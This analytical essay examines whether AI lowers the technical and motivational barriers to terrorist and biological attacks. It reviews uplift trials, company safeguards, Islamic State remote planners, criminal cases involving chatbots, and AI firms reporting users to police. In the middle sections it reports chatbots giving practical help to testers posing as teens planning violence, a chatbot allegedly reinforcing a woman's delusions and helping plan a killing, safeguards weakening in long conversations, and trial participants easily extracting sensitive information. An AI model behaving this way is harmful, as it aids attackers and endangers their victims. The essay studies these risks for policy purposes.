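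Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) raise a different objection in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They write that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. If they are right, the history of state programmes makes the barrier look higher than it is, because states were attempting something more demanding. They and their co-authors at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, but experienced people may underestimate how hard a beginner finds the basics. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, similarly expects AI to substitute for some knowledge that people used to gain over decades, though it says the immediate effect is to lower informational barriers.

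People can also pick up tacit knowledge from one another without AI. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue that fighters learn practical skills in war that online sources cannot teach, and later take those skills elsewhere. They cite drone attacks by Mexican cartels, which rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. Cartel members have reportedly sought drone training in Ukraine, but they acknowledge that the rise in attacks came before those reports. They think AI makes planning easier, but that major obstacles to carrying out an attack remain.

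### Trials of AI assistance

Researchers can test both sides' claims. If missing information is the main obstacle, novices with AI should do much better than novices without it. If the main obstacle is lack of practice, AI should help novices much more with written tasks than with lab work.

In the first well-known trial, in 2024, Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack on paper. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had an AI model. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64), according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). With only 15 teams, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and its models dated from the summer of 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

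Later trials were larger or used better models. Gupta and colleagues describe Amazon's planning trial of a model it had not yet released. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Two other trials put people in a laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot with staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), describes a much larger trial by the non-profit Active Site. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has also run several trials.

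In each trial in the table, the comparison group had the internet but no AI.

| Trial | Participants | AI models | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Summer 2023 | Viability of written plans | No significant difference (p = 0.64) |
| Amazon (Gupta and colleagues) | 527 people with little relevant training | Unreleased model | Experts' ratings of written plans | "Material" uplift for radiological weapons only |
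| Zhang and colleagues | 57 biology novices | Mid-2025 | Accuracy on eight sets of problems | 4.16 times as accurate with AI (95% interval 2.63–6.87) |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | 33 biologists with doctorates | 2026 | Score on written biology tasks | 0.64 with AI, 0.37 without; statistically significant |
| Los Alamos pilot | 10 staff new to laboratory work | OpenAI's o1, from 2024 | Progress in a laboratory | Slightly better with AI; not significant |
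| Active Site (Hong and colleagues) | 153 laboratory novices | Mid-2025 | Completing a core set of laboratory tasks | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without; ratio 0.79 (95% interval 0.24–2.62) |

### Results on paper

Zhang and colleagues found the largest effect. Their novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks and could consult several models. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four problem sets for which expert scores were available. That comparison favors the novices, since the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Comparing novices with and without AI is fairer, although some participants had tested AI models before and may have been better than average at using them.

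The models working alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. They may have asked poor questions or overruled correct answers. People may get better at using models, and a model that works through a problem by itself depends less on its user.

Anthropic's trial in the table also found a clear benefit for biologists with doctorates. In an earlier trial, in 2025, access to Claude Opus 4.5 nearly doubled such experts' performance on a virology task. But *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that no participant in a planning trial produced a plan that expert graders considered both highly uplifted and credibly executable.

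Amazon's results look quite different from those of Zhang and colleagues, partly because Amazon set a harder task. Its participants had to write a plan for a lone attacker with $7,500 (or, in the nuclear scenario, a smuggler with $75,000). None had finished a relevant degree. Some used the model from the start, some never had it, and others wrote a plan without it and then revised the plan with it. Experts who did not know which plans had involved AI rated every stage.

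Amazon called the uplift "material" only if the model improved the same kind of rating both when people started from nothing and when they revised a plan. Each improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The model still helped in the chemical scenario, where it improved some operational aspects of revised plans but not of new ones. Amazon then added safeguards and repeated the test, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

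Good instructions did not always produce better plans. Experts rated the model's teaching as at least as good as an experienced specialist's in 19% of the biological cases and 69% of the chemical ones, yet participants showed no material uplift in either domain. Perhaps people could find much of the same information with a search engine, or the participants couldn't turn good explanations into a sound plan. Grading a model's answers to difficult questions is therefore a poor way to measure how much it helps someone. The experts' ratings were also forecasts, since nobody tried to carry out the plans.

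### Results in the laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. Active Site's trial, which came closest to testing whether AI can replace practical training, examined whether novices could turn such expertise into laboratory work.

Between June and August 2025, 153 people from the Boston area worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, half had a background in biological subjects, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They had safety training but no teacher. Half, chosen at random, could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The tasks were harmless but drew on skills that also matter for making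 a virus. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

Only four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts taken before the results were out. The forecasters predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without, or about 21 and nine people. They overestimated how many would succeed in both groups, but by much more in the group with AI.

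So few people succeeded that the main result is a very imprecise estimate of any effect. The 95% interval runs from a quarter of the internet group's success rate to more than two and a half times it. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, their trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the difference.

People with AI made more partial progress and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. On one task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they finished about six days sooner. A later analysis pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. But together with the progress on individual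 steps, it makes a modest benefit more likely than none.

Even if the effect were at the top of that range, most of the novices would still have been unable to finish. If 6.6% succeed without AI, about 17% (6.6% × 2.62) would succeed with it.

Participants' opinions fit the idea that some skills are hard to put into words. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because a video can show a technique. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

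The Los Alamos pilot was far too small to produce conclusive results, and its researchers came to doubt that they should aim for statistical significance. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends describing in detail how AI changes what people do. Such descriptions would help explain why someone succeeds or fails, but a government deciding whether to restrict a model also needs to know how often people succeed.

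### Poor hands or poor advice?

Many people took the Active Site result as support for the tacit-knowledge argument. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and AI conversations and found another explanation. One task began with a decision that required no manual skill, and the models often got it wrong.

Only 29 people in the AI group used an approach that could have worked. The original analysis had counted 56 as making this decision correctly, but many of them had requested several options, some right and some wrong, and later used the wrong ones. Because only 12 of the 56 succeeded, the higher count made poor technique seem responsible for most of the failures.

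| | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| People in the AI group with a workable approach | 56 | 29 |
| People who succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those with a workable approach | 21% | 41% |

If all 60 people who got as far as this decision had made it correctly and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because people who noticed or avoided the models' mistakes may also have been more careful in the laboratory. A considerable practical barrier would still remain, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable approach failed.

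The finding supports part of each side's case. Novices followed bad advice because they could not tell it was bad, as Ouagrham-Gormley would expect. But this obstacle shrinks as models make fewer mistakes, even if the user learns nothing. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important errors and answer badly worded questions better. They expect future trials to show more uplift. That forecast is reasonable, but it is based on checks of the newer models' advice rather than observation of novices using it.

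SecureBio staff helped write this reanalysis, the essay by Jia and colleagues, and the paper by Zhang and colleagues on their trial. Much of the case for large or growing uplift therefore comes from one group of researchers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, partly funded the Active Site trial, though the funders had no authority over its design or conduct.

### How far the trials apply to real attackers

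Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift trials for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*. Two members of the Active Site team co-wrote the paper, so it is partly an account by the trials' own researchers of the difficulties they faced. One interviewee pointed out that a trial has to restrict people to a particular route, so finding no uplift on that route doesn't rule out uplift on others.

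The participants also differ from attackers. They are students and professionals who volunteer for legal work, which researchers supervise for safety. An attacker might be more determined, but might also be isolated, impulsive or afraid of discovery. Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so every trial has to assume that volunteers learn and make mistakes in roughly the same way as attackers do.

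Trials are easier than a real attempt in some ways. Active Site supplied the building, equipment and materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. Outside a trial, a person would have to obtain everything and make the stages fit together, which is where Ouagrham-Gormley expects most programmes to fail. This should lower the success rate with and without AI, but the effect on uplift, the difference between the two rates, is less clear. AI might help a great deal with organising a project, but it might not help at all when a supplier refuses to sell.

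Other differences make the trials look harder than a real attempt. The Active Site participants attended for about 150 hours on average and could not study the tasks at home. At the same pace, someone with a year would get more than six times as much practice. With more practice, people might gain more from AI because they would learn to ask better questions, or gain less because they would depend less on advice.

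The models also go out of date quickly. Active Site published in February 2026, about six months after its trial ended, and by then companies had released better models. Rerunning a test made up only of questions on a newer model takes hours, but rerunning a laboratory trial takes months and new participants. The models can even change during a trial, as when OpenAI's GPT-5 became available to Active Site's participants about two weeks before the end.

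The comparison group also changes over time. Paskov and colleagues note that AI is now part of many everyday tools, so an internet without it is becoming an artificial comparison. If each new model is compared only with the one before it, every step may look small while the total gain becomes large. One interviewee called this the "boiling frog" problem. To assess the risk of attacks, it is more useful to compare what people can do with AI to what they could do before they had any help from it.

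Given these limits, the Active Site result is a reasonable estimate for inexperienced people using mid-2025 models for a couple of months, but a poor upper limit for late 2026.

### Official and company assessments in late 2026

Anthropic divides dangerous chemical and biological capability into two levels. A model at the first level, CB-1, could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. A model at the second, CB-2, could help develop new ones, which requires close to the ability of a world-leading expert. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) treats the model as having CB-1 capability but not CB-2, the same judgement Anthropic had reached about Claude Mythos 5.1.

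Companies treat a model as having a capability partly as a precaution. No company could ethically have a novice try to make a weapon with the model's help, so the judgement rests on tests of knowledge, written plans and experts' opinions, the kinds of test on which AI does best. It is still a serious statement for a company to make about its own product, and it concerns newer models than any in the laboratory trials.

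According to *CB Threat Models*, Claude Mythos Preview stayed below the second level because it tended to suggest complicated approaches over practical ones and was poor at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones. An experienced scientist could often make up for these weaknesses, but a novice could not.

In October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute had found models getting better at biology questions, but that the models it tested still struggled to complete a design task from start to finish.

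AI agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves, could reduce the expertise a user needs. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, tested seven agents on specialised biological software and found that they could begin to operate it, which might otherwise take training. This ability matters mostly for designing something new, which an attacker content with a known weapon could skip, and all the laboratory work would remain after the design was finished. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude had designed proteins against 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs.

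Companies try to keep these abilities from people who might misuse them without taking them away from scientists. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model, but Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos and explain what they need it for. Strict filters also stop a lot of harmless work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85%, because so many had been legitimate, but still barred sensitive fields such as virology and toxicology.

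It is easier to establish that such safeguards exist than how well they work. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models of mid-2025. Companies have since added stronger protections to some products, so that figure is a poor guide to late 2026, but it is a reason not to assume that a refusal policy works as intended. A company's safeguards also cover only the models it runs.

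Vetting shifts some of the risk to people who pass it. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases in which Anthropic blocked risky biological research with Claude. The users were scientists who may not have intended any harm. But if the FBI was right about the 2001 anthrax letters, the sender was a government scientist who would have passed most such checks.

### Which parts of the barrier AI lowers

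"Technical skill" covers several obstacles, and the evidence about AI is much better for some than for others.

| What the work requires | Evidence | How far AI lowers the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Information and planning | Large gains on written problems; mixed results for whole attack plans | Considerably |
| Judging whether advice is right | Novices followed wrong advice in 2025; newer models make fewer mistakes | Partly, and increasingly |
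| Hands-on skill | About 1.4 times the success on a typical task, though no effect is also possible | Probably a little with 2025 models; unmeasured with later ones |
| Materials and equipment | Laboratory trials supplied them; other trials tested only written plans | Little direct evidence |
| Teamwork and management | Histories of weapons programmes, but no trials | Unknown |

Materials may deserve more attention now than when few people knew how to use them. Someone can learn from advice what a project needs, but a person or company still has to supply it. Ouagrham-Gormley recommends stronger export controls partly because they force a secret programme to use ill-matched equipment, which creates problems it lacks the skills to solve. Her reasoning holds up well even if she underestimates AI, because controls on physical goods do not depend on keeping information secret.

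She is less convincing when she argues that fears about such technologies have often exceeded what the evidence supported, so governments should not respond first with regulation. Waiting for observations of scientists at work makes sense if models change slowly, but the models in Active Site's trial were out of date by the time it was published. A policy that waits for such results will always address the previous generation of models.

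None of the trials in the table tested explosives, which is a large gap because bombs have killed far more people than CBRN weapons and many bomb plots have failed. Written instructions for bombs have circulated for decades, so AI may add less information than it does in biology. But explosives demand less practice than biological work, so advice might be enough for more people. A small improvement in the skills of people like the New Orleans attacker, whose bombs killed nobody, could matter more in the near future than a large improvement for the few who want a biological weapon.

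In biology and chemistry, AI may most help people who have a relevant degree and some practice, and who know the basic techniques but not the particular problem. A complete beginner cannot do the laboratory work, and a specialist like the sender of the anthrax letters needed no help. Al-Qaeda's Yazid Sufaat, who was trusted but barely qualified, was roughly in the middle group. If a model can supply some of the expertise such a person lacks, a group can choose from the people it already trusts instead of searching for a specialist. Both laboratory trials recruited beginners, so neither measured how much AI would help someone like Sufaat.

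## What AI does to motivation, persistence and secrecy

Technical help is useful only to people who are still trying to carry out an attack. Many would-be attackers never carry one out because they lose heart, quarrel with their accomplices or tell someone who calls the police. A chatbot available at any hour could make each of these more or less likely. Researchers can't ethically test this by coaching people towards violence, so the evidence comes from human coaches who did so online, a small number of criminal cases, and experiments on milder beliefs.

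### Islamic State's remote planners

Between about 2014 and 2017, Islamic State operatives used social media and encrypted messages to coach sympathisers in other countries. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *“Virtual Planners” in the Arsenal of Islamic State External Operations* (2018), the group's leaders turned to this method when military pressure, police work and tighter security on the Turkish border made it harder to send fighters home. Some of the people involved had older ties, although HSToday, a website on homeland security, describes such plots as involving sustained online guidance and no physical link to the group. Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman write that planners worked with people from their own countries, partly to use existing contacts. For example, the Australian planner Neil Prakash and the cell he advised in 2015 had links to the same Islamic centre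 in Melbourne.

Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens (2017), in *The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State's Virtual Entrepreneurs*, traced these contacts through court filings and interviews. They counted 38 plots and attacks in the United States inspired by Islamic State between March 2014 and March 2017, at least eight (21%) of which involved contact with remote planners. Together with six other cases, mostly about travel to join the group, these involved 19 Americans.

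Much of the planners' help was encouragement. Junaid Hussain, a British former hacker based in Syria, persuaded an Ohio man who had wanted to travel there to plan an attack at home, and praised him after his first target practice. Another planner told a man in New York State that he had to prove himself with an attack before he could join the group in Libya. One plotter asked Hussain, through a friend, whether he was allowed to die while attacking the police, and Hussain said yes. A Minnesota man, however, refused when Hussain and a colleague asked him to carry out an attack.

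Only one of the eight American plots led to the planned attack. In May 2015 two gunmen opened fire outside a contest for drawings of the Prophet Muhammad in Garland, Texas, and died without killing anyone. Members of two other plots attacked officers who approached them or came to search a house. One in eight is well below the 28% of American mass-casualty plots in which someone used a weapon, but with only eight plots, there would be about a 30% chance of seeing one attack or none even if coaching made no difference.

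Coaching was more common in Europe. An analysis by Nesser and two colleagues, cited by Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens, found that 19 of 38 plots and attacks linked to Islamic State involved online instruction. Some of these killed people, including an elderly priest in Normandy and a police couple near Paris. But most deaths from jihadist attacks in Europe in those years came from attacks by cells that Islamic State had trained in person and from the truck attack in Nice, whose driver had no known contact with a planner.

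Contact with a planner also exposed the plotters. A man in Boston came under surveillance partly because of his conversations with Hussain. A planner introduced a former soldier in Virginia to a supposed fellow supporter who was an FBI informant. The New York plotter's three accomplices all worked for the FBI. Encryption hid what people wrote better than it hid the fact that they were in touch. On the day of the Garland attack, one gunman exchanged 109 messages with someone overseas, and the FBI could not read them. The planners were also vulnerable, and at least four died in 2015 and 2016, most in targeted strikes.

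Unlike the planners, a chatbot cannot be killed in an airstrike or unknowingly introduce its user to an informant. But the planners had authority because they belonged to Islamic State and lived in its territory, and Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens think they might have lost credibility if they had lived elsewhere. A chatbot cannot admit anyone to a movement or promise that its members will honour him. The planners also wanted the attacks to happen, whereas AI companies train their chatbots to refuse to help with them.

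### Attackers who used chatbots

On 17 May 2025 a bomb wrecked a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and killed the bomber, Guy Edward Bartkus. He had met Daniel Park in fringe online forums, where they shared a belief that people should not have children, according to Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz (2025), in *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber*. The Justice Department accused Park of paying for and shipping materials for the bomb, in *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*. Fox News' *Large explosion occurs outside Palm Springs fertility clinic* reports that the criminal complaint also alleged that Park had used an AI chatbot to look for information. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1104* goes further than this account of the complaint, saying that both men reportedly used a chatbot.

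The chatbot probably made little difference to the result, though it may have saved the two men some time. Park had allegedly supplied materials and spent about two weeks at Bartkus's home working on the project with him, which no chatbot could have done. Park died in custody in June 2025, so no trial tested the allegations.

A month before the Palm Springs bombing, a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, from the legal newsletter theinnovationattorney, reports that court documents show the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, had more than 200 conversations with ChatGPT beforehand, some of them about matters relevant to the attack. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation in April 2026 and accused the chatbot of acting as an accomplice, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU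 Shooting Role* (2026). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible and says the chatbot only gave factual information, according to Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026).

A campus shooting takes little skill, so Ikner could have attacked without a chatbot. Its answers might still have affected how many people he shot, and many conversations without an objection might have made the plan seem more acceptable. The public record does not settle either point. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, so some attackers would have used it even if it had no influence on violence, just as some used search engines.

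In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) accuses the company of ignoring warnings and releasing a product that encourages violence and self-harm. Eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued in October. They allege that ChatGPT reinforces users' delusions and helps them plan violence, including mass shootings, according to Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

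OpenAI replied to the eight states that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system could be perfect, and that it would keep adding safeguards. Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying it's hurting kids* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the suits may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, though the states doubt that this version is any safer. The suits rely on consumer protection law, so they may depend on whether OpenAI misled the public about its product. A court could rule against the company without deciding whether ChatGPT caused any particular attack.

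### Reinforcing or discouraging a violent wish

People who have violent thoughts often hear objections from friends, relatives or their own conscience. A chatbot that tends to agree with its user could weaken these objections, especially for someone with few other people to talk to. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT reinforced a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then helped her plan to kill him. If this is true, the chatbot strengthened her motive as well as helping with the plan. The lawsuit gives only one side's account, and the alleged plot had a single target.

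Tests show that chatbots respond very differently to users interested in violence. In late 2025 CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds with such an interest and collected 720 responses from ten chatbots. Eight gave practical help, according to SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026). AI CERTs, a training company, reports that Anthropic's Claude refused 68% of requests and discouraged violence in most of its refusals, while Character.AI sometimes encouraged it. The chatbots tested are now about a year old, but refusals are still unreliable. In *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, Meyer (2026) reports that four leading chatbots helped federal investigators who posed as ordinary users.

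Short tests may also miss some safeguard failures. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Someone nursing a grievance is more likely to have such conversations than a tester who sends two prompts.

Conversation can also weaken false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked about 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed. Some then discussed it with an OpenAI model told to argue against it, and others talked to the model about something unrelated. Among people who discussed the theory, belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and most of the effect remained two months later. The model seems to have worked because it could answer each person's own reasons in detail, which a leaflet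 can't do and a relative may be too tired to do.

Chatbots can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and other colleagues told a model to argue for theories that participants were unsure about. The model raised belief in those theories about as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against them. A chatbot's effect therefore depends heavily on what its developer or user has told it to do.

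Neither experiment measured violent intent, and McCauley and Moskalenko's two pyramids suggest that changing someone's opinion may do little to change what they do. The participants had also agreed to hear a counterargument, whereas a committed extremist might close the conversation or choose a more agreeable chatbot. The experiments make it plausible that a chatbot could talk some people out of violence, most likely people who are still undecided. They don't show whether chatbots in ordinary use discourage more violence than they encourage.

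### Keeping a discouraged planner going

After a setback, a chatbot could suggest another approach within seconds, before the planner loses hope. It could also divide the project into smaller steps and repeat an explanation as often as needed. Such help would matter most for long projects, since Righetti's best guess is that only about 8% of people who work towards an attack for a month are still doing so after a year.

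Islamic State's planners tried to provide this kind of support. One sent advice and encouragement to a discouraged sympathiser and arranged for $700 to reach another sympathiser. But the results suggest that patient encouragement is not enough. Planners spent at least 17 months trying to get a small group in India to act, and the police arrested its members before they carried out an attack.

Unlike most chatbots, human planners could also write first. If a man stops answering his coach, the coach may message him to ask what has happened. Chatbots usually send nothing when a user stops opening them, so his plan can easily lapse. Products that send reminders or start conversations reduce this difference, as would an AI agent that kept working on a task while its user did something else.

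Talking to a chatbot might replace action for some people. Jenkins described online enthusiasts who made threats and then went for a beer instead of acting, and a chatbot that is always attentive could satisfy the same wish to feel important. No study has measured either effect on people planning violence. The effect on persistence could be considerable for an attack that takes a year to prepare, but it can hardly matter for someone who decides to attack and uses a kitchen knife the same day.

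### Doing the work of accomplices

In a March letter, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) was concerned that AI agents could plan and adapt extremist activities on their own. If agents could do work that once needed a person, a planner would need to recruit and trust fewer people. American plotters who tried to recruit others were much less likely to get as far as using a weapon, so avoiding recruitment could be an advantage.

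The gain in secrecy depends on whether the AI service itself might expose the plot. Suppose, as before, that each person has a 5% chance of giving the plan away, and that AI allows three people to do the work of five.

| Plot | Chance that the AI service exposes it | Chance that it stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Five people, no AI | – | 77% |
| Three people with AI | 0% | 86% |
| Three people with AI | 5% | 81% |
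| Three people with AI | 10% | 77% |
| Three people with AI | 20% | 69% |

A 10% chance that the AI company reports the plot would cancel the benefit of having two fewer accomplices. If a pair becomes a lone actor, the gain is smaller. The chance of staying undetected rises from 90% to 95%, and a 5% chance of being reported by the company would cancel that. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real risk of exposure.

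AI also cannot yet replace everything that accomplices do. In Palm Springs, the two men had a chatbot but still worked together in person. Park allegedly contributed money, materials and labour, and the two shared a belief that almost nobody else held. A chatbot can give advice and draft plans, but it cannot do physical work or be there in person to steady a frightened attacker on the day.

Accomplices can hold a plotter back as well as help. Djebril Amara said he had shelved his plan to attack a French base after his associate showed little enthusiasm. An AI assistant that did every task would not show such reluctance, although one that refused would be a greater obstacle than an unenthusiastic friend. Replacing accomplices with AI could remove some moral restraint along with the risk of betrayal. This matters more for a small group of friends than for an organisation like Aum, whose leaders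 had already taught members to ignore their doubts.

### A record that others can find

The company that runs a commercial chatbot can read what users confide in it. Automated systems at OpenAI flag messages about harming others, and human reviewers then decide whether to ban the account or tell the police.

This has led to arrests. A 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed the chats to the local sheriff about six days before his arrest on 29 May 2026, according to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿's *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026). Detectives compared the chats with texts he had sent her and judged the threat credible. He later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to the Korean journalist 박's *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (2026). His lawyer said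 he owned no guns, so he may never have been close to an attack. 박 dates the chats to March. If that is right, the man's deadline passed about two months before his arrest, and the report reached the sheriff too late to prevent a murder by that date.

An alert from ChatGPT's safety system also reached police in Brazil through the FBI, and they arrested a 36-year-old farmer over an alleged plan to kill his eight-year-old son (Barić, 2026, *ChatGPT spriječio ubojstvo dječaka (8), uzbuna stigla do FBI-ja, uhićen 36-godišnji poljoprivrednik*). Anthropic has reported a user too, a woman in Florida who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about her violent ideas (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*). The farmer allegedly targeted a relative, not a crowd of strangers. These cases show that monitoring can find people who say plainly what they intend, but not that it has stopped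 a mass-casualty attack.

In Canada, monitoring picked up a future mass killer but did not prevent the attack. In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police, according to *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police*, a Particle.news summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. The company banned the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar attacked in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killing eight people and injuring 27, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. OpenAI contacted the police only after the attack, Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* reports.

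In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote that the reviewers had not seen credible and imminent planning. After the attack, the company discovered that Van Rootselaar had used a second account, which its system for detecting banned users had missed. The ban therefore had not ended Van Rootselaar's access to ChatGPT, and it may have made any later warning signs harder to find. No public evidence shows that ChatGPT helped with the attack. It is also unclear whether a report to the police in June would have prevented it, since they would have had to find grounds to act and keep paying attention for eight months.

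O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria and would now report such an account. A user no longer has to reveal a target, method and time before the company can treat a threat as imminent. The looser criteria should catch more dangerous people, but they will also catch many who are only angry or writing fiction. Suppose 100 of 300 million users will attack someone, and reviewers correctly identify 90 of them while wrongly flagging only one in 1,000 of the rest. The reviewers would flag about 300,000 people who are no danger, more than 3,000 for each attacker they identified. Companies therefore need some threshold for reporting users, although any threshold will miss some dangerous people.

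Companies also have no clear legal duty to report planned violence, according to AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures* (2026), so whether they report it depends mostly on their own policies. The police can ask for records. Government requests for the content of users' conversations rose from 75 in the second half of 2025 to 146 in the first half of 2026, and emergency requests rose from 10 to 28, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. These figures cover every kind of crime. Many of the requests presumably come after a crime, when a record can help convict someone but can no longer protect the victims.

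Chatbots might also reduce the tips that stop plots, because someone who confides in a chatbot may have less need to tell other people. Tips from community members, friends and relatives alerted the authorities to more than 40% of foiled American mass-casualty plots. Arizona's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT has at times discouraged teenagers from sharing personal information with parents, friends or the authorities. If would-be attackers confide in chatbots instead of relatives, the effect depends on whether a company's reviewers are more likely to act than the relatives would have been. The company can search every conversation, but a relative may know things the conversations don't show, such as whether the person has just bought a gun.

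### Models with no company behind them

Monitoring, account bans and reports to police work only on a service that a company runs. Anyone can download certain AI models and use them on a private computer, where no reviewer sees the conversation and there is no account to ban. The model may still refuse some requests, but its developer cannot monitor a copy that someone already has or add safeguards to it. With a downloaded model, the chance in the earlier example that the AI service exposes the plot falls to zero.

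Police who seize the user's computer may still find conversations with a private model, and the user's purchases, travel and remarks to other people are as visible as before. Setting up a private model also takes some effort, and many people who reveal violent plans to ChatGPT do not seem to have thought about who might read them.

A weaker model gives a user less help with technical work on a difficult weapon. But encouraging someone takes much less expertise than solving a laboratory problem, so an older or smaller model may do it nearly as well. Controls on the most capable models could therefore limit technical help but do little about a private chatbot that agrees with everything its user says.

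## How much the number of attacks changes when a barrier falls

The share of plotters who get past a barrier usually does not predict how much attacks would increase if AI removed that barrier completely. If one in twenty used to get past it, we might expect twenty times as many attacks once it is gone, but the actual number could be far lower or far higher.

### People who pass one stage are more likely to pass the next

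The expected number of attacks in a year is

*N* × *m* × *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>n</sub>

Here *N* is the number of people, *m* is the share who try, *p*<sub>1</sub> is the chance that someone who tries passes the first stage, *p*<sub>2</sub> is the chance that someone who passes the first stage also passes the second, and so on. Kempkey and colleagues use a shorter version for terrorism (attempt rate × success rate × severity) and judge that AI help with planning probably raises the attempt and success rates.

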